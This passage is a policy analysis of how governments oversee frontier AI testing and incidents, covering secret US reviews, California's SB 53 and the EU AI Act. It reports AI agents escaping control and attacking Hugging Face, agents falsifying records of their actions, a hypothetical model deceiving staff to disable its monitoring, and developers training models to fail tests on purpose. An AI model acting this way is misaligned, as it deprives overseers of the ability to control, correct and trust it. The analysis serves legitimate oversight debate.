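The earliest of those messages in the index dates from 25 June, so the government was clearing partners about five weeks before it finished the framework. The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse through which the government and industry share information about software flaws. Those terms might show whether a software owner would learn of a flaw found during a test.

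The government cites national security as one reason for withholding the framework, under an exemption that covers only classified information. Yet TecnoAndroid had described parts of the process as classified but not the framework itself. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson had also argued that the government need not "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified. Either TecnoAndroid was wrong about some or all of the framework, or officials classified it later.

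As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons. Congress may have more success because the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't apply to it, though the White House could still resist a subpoena. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry.

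### Whether the tests should be secret

If the government published its test questions, developers could train their models on them. Such training would raise scores on most benchmarks, but here a developer might want a lower score to avoid a month of review. Suppose the test has 200 hacking tasks, the threshold for review is 50 per cent and a model can solve 120 tasks. The developer could train the model to fail 25 of those 120. The model would then score 47.5 per cent and avoid the review, but it would be just as good at other hacking tasks.

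The results can also be sensitive. Semafor's columnist argues that the review is mainly useful for giving the American government a head start, including in offensive hacking, which any government would want to keep private. If the NSA found that a model could break into a common type of firewall and published the result, criminals would learn where to look, and foreign governments might learn which of their own systems were exposed.

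These are good reasons to withhold the tasks and some results, but not to conceal which companies take part, who the testers are or how long they have with a model. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* says that some details should stay classified but that there is no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it. Publishing the exact threshold is harder to justify, because a developer could then stop trying to draw out a model's abilities just below it.

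Secret tests can help the government protect its own networks and warn its partners, but they do little to reassure anyone else. When a company releases a model, an outsider can't tell whether government testers found nothing serious, found a danger and accepted it, or never received the model. Homeland Security Newswire adds that secrecy invites suspicion of political favouritism, whether the government approves a model or blocks it.

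Smaller companies that missed the August briefing had to decide whether to take part without having seen the terms, a problem that Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* anticipated. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

The government could publish a short notice for each model, with the dates of the tests, the safeguards removed and whether the model counted as covered. The notice would be of little use to an attacker, and Britain's AI Security Institute publishes far more. It would not prove that the tests were any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on institutional faith alone, but the public would still have to take a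 good deal on faith if the notice left out the results.

### American testers first

On 25 September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the United States had reviewed them. The quoted reason was "because they're American companies". The public may learn less if the institute has to wait, because it publishes results and American agencies mostly don't.

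Evidence from Britain is consistent with the request but does not confirm it. The institute said in a letter published in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said that, after conversations with the Americans, he was confident Britain could test the newest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement would last.

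The request is defensible because a company's home government has the most direct responsibility for it, and every extra tester gives thieves another place to steal an unreleased model. But a second team needs enough time to catch what the first one missed. In the earlier example, British testers would have three weeks before the public release if they waited for the American review to finish, and no time if they also had to wait for the trusted partners to finish.

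It is also unclear whether the framework turns this request into a rule. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and conduct, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. It also promises to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to have a committee of independent directors oversee the process. According to the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditors' reports go to that committee. Those passages do not require a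 company to send the reports to the government or publish them.

The signatories nonetheless expect the accord to give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Customers and the public would have to base that confidence on knowing that an auditor had reported, since they might not learn what it found. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord also sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

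Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set deadlines, listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls. They are to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. A company could therefore meet the deadlines while hiring its auditor a month before adopting the standards to be audited.

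Companies can disclose more than the accord requires. OpenAI linked its November agreements with four outside assessors to the accord and promised further reports, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But another signatory could keep its auditor's findings entirely private.

David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and gave companies a lot of freedom. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law, but they set no date.

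## California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed

California has had a modest but binding law since 1 January 2026. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits of the largest developers and a "kill switch" for their models. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". The legislature responded with Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes what the legislature left out, including the kill switch and a power for the state's attorney general to write further rules.

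### Who must report what

The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

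SB 53 sets up four flows of information, two to the public and two to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| | Who provides it | Contents | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Large developers | How the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights, handles incidents and manages internal use | Review every year; publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
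| Transparency report | All covered developers | Release date, intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators | No later than release | The public |
| Internal-use summary | Large developers | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The office, in confidence |
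| Incident report | All covered developers | Date, short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use | 15 days from discovery | The office, in confidence |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A developer can use its system card as the transparency report. The law removes some of the excuses companies gave for late or missing cards in 2025. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, but SB 53 makes no exception for experimental releases. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but the law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

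Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

A large developer that fails to publish or report, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. That maximum equals 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clause does not mention smaller developers, although they must also publish basic transparency reports and report incidents.

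The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager if they reasonably believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law. The company can't use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. An engineer who comes across a problem outside their own job is not covered and has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

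### One model from first use to release

Suppose a large developer finishes a model in January, uses it internally for several months and releases it in September. It sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter.

| Date | Event | The office receives | The public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Staff start using the model | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 February | A test suggests the model could help someone make a biological weapon | Nothing | Nothing |
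| 31 March | The first quarter ends | A summary of the risk from internal use | Nothing |
| 12 April | During a test, the model breaks into another company's server and does $2 million of damage | Nothing | Nothing |
| 25 May | Staff discover that the model deceived them to disable its monitoring during ordinary work, which shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | An incident report by 9 June | Nothing |
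| 30 June | The second quarter ends | Another summary | Nothing |
| 1 September | The company releases the model | The published report | A transparency report |
| The following year | The office publishes its annual summary of incidents | – | Perhaps the May incident, without the company's name |

The office first hears of the model 80 days after staff start using it, and the public first hears of it after 234 days. The transparency report need not mention the events of April or May, because it covers risk assessments, not incidents. If the company never releases the model, the public gets no report on it.

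The law does not require notice before testing or training. A developer that sets its own schedule for internal-use summaries must give that schedule to the office in writing, but the schedule need not include test dates.

Developers can also keep many completed tests private. Those below the revenue limit do not have to publish any results. Large developers do not have to disclose tests of lesser dangers, such as whether a model could steal $10 million from a bank, or exploratory tests outside their frameworks. Giving a model to METR for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so it does not trigger a transparency report.

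Where SB 53 requires developers to report results, a summary is enough. A California Assembly committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no specific standards for disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. A company could therefore leave the number of attempts, the tools and the human baseline out of its summary.

### The first year

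The Office of Emergency Services has opened a portal where developers can file both kinds of confidential report and members of the public can report incidents. In May 2026, the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explained how to use the portal but gave no count of filings. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported until the office publishes its first annual summary, which is due in 2027.

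Published documents are easier to check, and they led to an early accusation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that because the model was rated High for cybersecurity, the framework required safeguards to prevent it from deceiving or sabotaging the company, and that OpenAI had not implemented them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that its tests suggested this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

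The attack on Hugging Face in July was a more serious test of the law. California officials said it did not meet the threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control, count only if someone dies or is injured. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion.

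The incident is closer to the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of what they had done. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this evaluation was designed to elicit hacking. A lawyer could argue that the incident qualified, but would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

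California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He had opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53. Unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices generally, so a breach of SB 53 could still come into the case. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

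The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to Bonta, the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and will continue to share information with Bonta's office. Its spokesman objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

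Even the order of events is in dispute. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its staff traced the activity after an internal alert and then contacted Hugging Face. A dated report filed with the state within days would have been useful evidence.

### How detailed a framework should be

In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to these problems. It presents SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that governments may entrench bad rules if they regulate too early and leave people exposed if they wait. The law lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that lawmakers can use in later laws. The guide's contributors include people who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services,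 so they know the law from several perspectives, but some now have an interest in how the state applies it.

Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make early. Outsiders can check a company's conduct against a detailed framework. For example, a company might promise to test every model with its safeguards off, make 20 attempts at each task, and delay release if the model completes more than half the tasks. If it then released a model that had completed 60 per cent, anyone who saw the results could identify the breach, which would not be possible if the company had promised only "appropriate testing".

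But because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own promises, it gives the company a reason to make vague ones. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much can depend on a single ambiguous condition. A very detailed framework can also go out of date, and a company might then have to choose between following a bad test and breaking the law.

Amendments are supposed to solve that problem, but the law lets a company publish a change up to 30 days after making it. A company could drop a condition on 1 March, release a model on 5 March that would have failed it, and publish the change on 31 March. Requiring companies to publish changes before they take effect would prevent this and still let them revise outdated tests.

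The state could also set a minimum by requiring every framework to specify the number of attempts, the safeguards in place and the result that would change the company's decision, while leaving the choice of tests to the company. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good argument against letting the state choose the tests, but a weaker one against requiring companies to disclose a standard list of facts.

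### How to sort incident reports

In September, Newsom ordered officials to recommend how to expand incident reporting to cover losses of control like those of the summer, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, which his office released on 18 November, would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

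A broader duty would produce many more reports. If six companies each had 80 losses of control a year, the number OpenAI has reportedly admitted, the office would receive 480 reports, or about nine a week. Most would probably concern agents that did something forbidden but harmless on a company's own computers.

It would be better to sort reports first by whether the model could still reach outside systems, and then by whether the company had fixed the fault that let it out. Sorting them by the damage done would be a mistake, because near misses would end up at the bottom. For example, the takeover of an internal service that OpenAI found on 5 July would have ranked low, though the attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

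The current form would not supply the answers. A developer must give the date, a short statement, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but need not name anyone affected. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. A developer could report an incident at the 15-day deadline and delete the logs the next day, unless another legal duty required it to keep them.

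Members of the public may be unable to explain why an incident qualifies, because the definitions depend on who trained the model and how. Hugging Face, for example, knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose system it was. The office could provisionally accept reports that lack this explanation and ask developers whether any of their models had been active at the time.

### How the state can check

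Before SB 53 took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's first year supports this view. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to inspect a company's computers or demand its test logs. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, but if his complaint is right, a company can provide very little in response and leave the state to go to court.

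California passed two further laws in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for certifying independent organisations to assess model safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires developers to hire an assessor or auditor. Illinois's SB 315 goes further, requiring yearly independent audits from 2028.

A yearly audit would be an improvement, but it would often come after models were already in use. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, then GPT-5.6, then GPT-6 Astra in September, so an auditor arriving at the end of that year would have had to examine three major models that customers had been using. The auditor could still check whether the company had followed its framework, if the company had kept the logs. New York is instead relying on a new permanent office in its Department of Financial Services that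 will assess large developers and publish annual reports.

California's November recommendations would require independent testing throughout training, development and release. Verifiers would need a state licence and would give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. For regulators, though not for the public, this would remove an important limit on METR's work at Anthropic, where the company could redact most of the key evidence.

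The state might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Good evidence from another industry suggests that assignment can help. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in an experiment published in 2013, randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

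The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assignment alone contributed. Rechecking a chimney is also simpler than rechecking a model, because there is an agreed way to measure smoke.

None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said in February that compulsory audits might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A federal law could still override whatever the state adopts.

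### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

A duty to report findings may discourage a company from investigating. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in 2012 how this can happen with product risks. A firm that can withhold bad results has less to fear from investigating, so it may investigate more than one that must disclose every result.

Suppose a test has a one in five chance of finding a dangerous ability in a model, and fixing the problem would cost the developer $20 million. Without a test, a dangerous model has a one in ten chance of causing an accident that costs the developer $400 million. Testing then costs $4 million on average (0.2 × 20) and not testing costs $8 million (0.2 × 0.1 × 400), so the developer tests. But if a duty to report adds $30 million in delays and investigations to every bad result, testing costs $10 million on average (0.2 × 50),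 and the developer is better off not testing.

| Rule | Average cost of testing | Average cost of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $4 million | $8 million |
| Duty to report | $10 million | $8 million |
| Duty to report, with a $1 million fine for not testing | $10 million | $9 million |
| Duty to report, with a $3 million fine for not testing | $10 million | $11 million |

These figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of the test and the harm to others. Still, they show that a duty to test may fail if the fine is too small. In this example, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not be enough even if the developer were certain to pay it, but New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation would be enough.

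SB 53 requires testing only indirectly. A large developer must explain how it assesses dangerous capabilities and then do what it has promised, but it decides what to promise. The ban on misleading statements doesn't compel testing either, because a company that has not tested for a danger can truthfully say it knows of none. Incident reporting has the same weakness, since the 15-day period starts when the company discovers the incident.

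The objection is weaker for abilities that companies want to measure anyway. A developer hoping to sell a model to security firms will test how well it hacks, even if it has to report the results. The risk is greater for searches that can only turn up problems, such as going through old logs for break-ins. Anthropic did search its logs in July and disclosed the break-ins it found, but this is weak evidence of how companies would behave under a stricter law. On California's reading of the threshold, SB 53 did not require companies to report break-ins like these. Under the November recommendations, Anthropic might have had to file four reports, each within 48 hours.

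If California widens the duty to report, it should therefore also require developers to look for problems. It could require them to monitor every run in which a capable model has tools and reduced safeguards, and start the reporting deadline when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the problem. For capability tests, it would have to specify a minimum effort, since a developer could otherwise comply with a few half-hearted attempts and truthfully report that the model had failed. Lower penalties for prompt reports, like those American pilots receive, would give developers even less reason to avoid looking.

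## The European Union's model reports

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to tell a regulator much more than California does, while the public receives a summary. The companies behind the most capable models must test them, document the tests and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on sale, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

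### Telling the Commission about a model

The strictest duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", one whose abilities rival those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold is a tenth of California's and probably low enough to cover GPT-4.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice may therefore be due before training has finished, and it doesn't include when the model will be tested. When notifying the Commission, the developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission must also publish a list of the models that qualify.

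Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires the developer to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (much the same as red-teaming), and to document that testing. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, protect the model against attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The article does not specify how much effort testers should make or set a deadline in days for reporting incidents.

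### The Code of Practice

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in those details. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out how developers can meet their duties under Article 55. The Commission accepts following the chapter as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but doing so is not conclusive proof.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Neither Meta nor any major Chinese developer is listed. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign because it thought the code went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must find another way to show that they meet them.

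A signatory first writes a framework for managing risk, which is the closest thing in the EU system to advance notice of a test. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable levels of danger, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. It must also name "trigger points" during development at which it will run lighter tests, such as each time the computing power used in training doubles. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its adoption, so it knows when tests should take place and can ask about any that seem missing.

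Before release, the signatory carries out a full assessment of at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Its testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a likely attacker could, and try to prevent the model from hiding them. They should have a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible and enough time to test it, which for most tests means at least 20 business days. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than a model already judged safe or the signatory has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

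The company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for mistakes in the tests. It then explains its decision in a Model Report.

| Subject | Full report to the AI Office | Published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | All relevant results, with the tasks, scoring, human baselines and at least five random samples from each test | High-level description of the results |
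| Elicitation | How testers drew out the model's abilities, and how the risk compares with and without safeguards | Nothing specific |
| Outside evaluators | Any available reports, the evaluators' access and resources, and why the company chose them or used none | Nothing specific |
| Decision to proceed | Why the risks are acceptable, what would overturn that judgement, and whether outsiders influenced it | Nothing specific |
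| Safeguards | Every safeguard and its limitations | High-level description |
| Next six months | Techniques the company plans to use, and how later models may differ | Nothing specific |

The model reports would give the AI Office most of the information on the STREAM checklist. They would also address Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's cards, because the company has to explain to the regulator, but to no one else, what would change its mind.

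The random samples make it harder for a company to show only its best transcripts, but five are too few to reliably reveal rare problems. In the Hugging Face case, investigators found that agents had falsified records in about 7 per cent of transcripts. At that rate, five samples would include no falsified record about 70 per cent of the time (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70), compared with about 3 per cent for 50 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should for an important test.

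### When the report arrives

A company must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and can redact the report only where national security law requires it. That exception could be important for American models, because the US government's new cyber tests are classified and a developer might be unable to share its model's results with the AI Office.

A company acting in good faith can also send the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version explaining why it decided to proceed. If it released a model on 1 September 2026, the full report could arrive on 22 September, after customers had been using the model for three weeks. Even a report sent on time can arrive on the day of release, so the AI Office may have no time to object beforehand. The system depends on correcting mistakes after release, which works poorly for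 open-weight models.

The company must update the report if something seriously undermines its case for the model's safety, such as an incident, a near miss or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour have stayed the same or a better model will replace it within a month. The company must give the AI Office each updated report within five business days of approving it.

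The public summary has no such timetable. A company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information from it. Anthropic's 200-page system cards go well beyond this minimum, mostly by choice.

### Incident reports

The code also sets deadlines for serious incidents, counted from the day a company learns that its model was involved:

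- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's control
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the victims, the model, the chain of events and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report analysing the cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep its records for at least five years, which would prevent it from deleting the logs soon after filing a report.

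OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own models on 20 July. If the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July. Anthropic had found its first three incidents by 24 July, which would make its deadline 29 July. California did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in.

As in California, a company has no reporting deadline for an incident it hasn't noticed. The code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to set up incident tracking in advance and to look for incidents in sources such as press reports and incident databases. It does not require them to search every test log, as Anthropic did to find its cases.

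### What the Commission can do

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 and require the developer to provide access. Under Article 93 it can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

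The power to demand access fills a gap that was obvious in spring 2026. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. But the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview without securing access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory powers, had already tested Mythos. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is building its own secure test environments.

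Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a company under investigation risks a fine if it replies only with old blog posts.

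### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients.

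Accounts differ on when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had questioned both companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) recounts. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists in November that the Commission had sent the companies specific questions about the incidents on 6 November. There may have been two rounds of questions. By her account, the Commission had held its new powers for about 14 weeks before it asked.

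The November questions covered how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But she said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She thought the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

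In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Whether the Act covers an internal test

Any such case could depend on whether the Act applies to tests inside a company. Constantin notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers dispute this. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of the unreleased research model, so OpenAI has a serious argument that the attack falls outside the Act.

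The Commission has some good replies. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale. Under one of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Some of the attacking agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release. Anthropic's incidents also involved models that it has since sold or shared with partners. The exclusion would not apply to any test run after a model reached the market.

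OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a code accepting that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The code doesn't change the scope of the Act, but it would make it awkward for them to argue that the Commission has no authority over internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the companies won the argument over internal tests, the AI Office could still read about finished models in their Model Reports, but it would have little power over the period in which the most serious incidents of 2026 took place.

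### Burden and confidentiality

About fifty members of the EU AI Champions Initiative, an industry group, called for a pause before the rules took effect, according to ActuIA's *AI Act*. The rules do impose a burden, since a company with several leading models could have to test each one against four kinds of risk, find outside evaluators and revise a long report twice a year.

Leading companies already do a good deal of what the code calls for. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's third draft with the companies' voluntary commitments and practices, collecting passages from their public documents relevant to each measure. This is useful evidence that the measures are feasible, though a company can abandon a voluntary practice when it becomes expensive. The code also lets smaller companies send less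 detailed reports, and it doesn't require outside testing for models that are no more dangerous than an approved one.

The objection is more convincing for companies that are not at the frontier. The code's chairs and vice-chairs wrote the safety chapter assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ calculations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one. Either change would also give the AI Office fewer unimportant reports to read.

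Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a Model Report describes techniques a company plans to use over the next six months, which its competitors would like to know. Article 78 obliges officials to protect such information, and companies can send their reports through a secure channel, but the information could still be stolen. When a journalist asked in May how the Commission would protect its access to advanced models, its spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. Companies would have more reason to be frank if the Commission let independent experts test its security and published their conclusion.

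### Secrecy and the AI Office's capacity

The most informative documents go to the AI Office, whose work the public can't see. As with the American government's tests, outsiders can't tell what official silence about a model means. The office's staff may not have finished reading the report, or the Commission may hesitate to provoke President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The company writes any published summary, so a summary can't show why officials have been silent.

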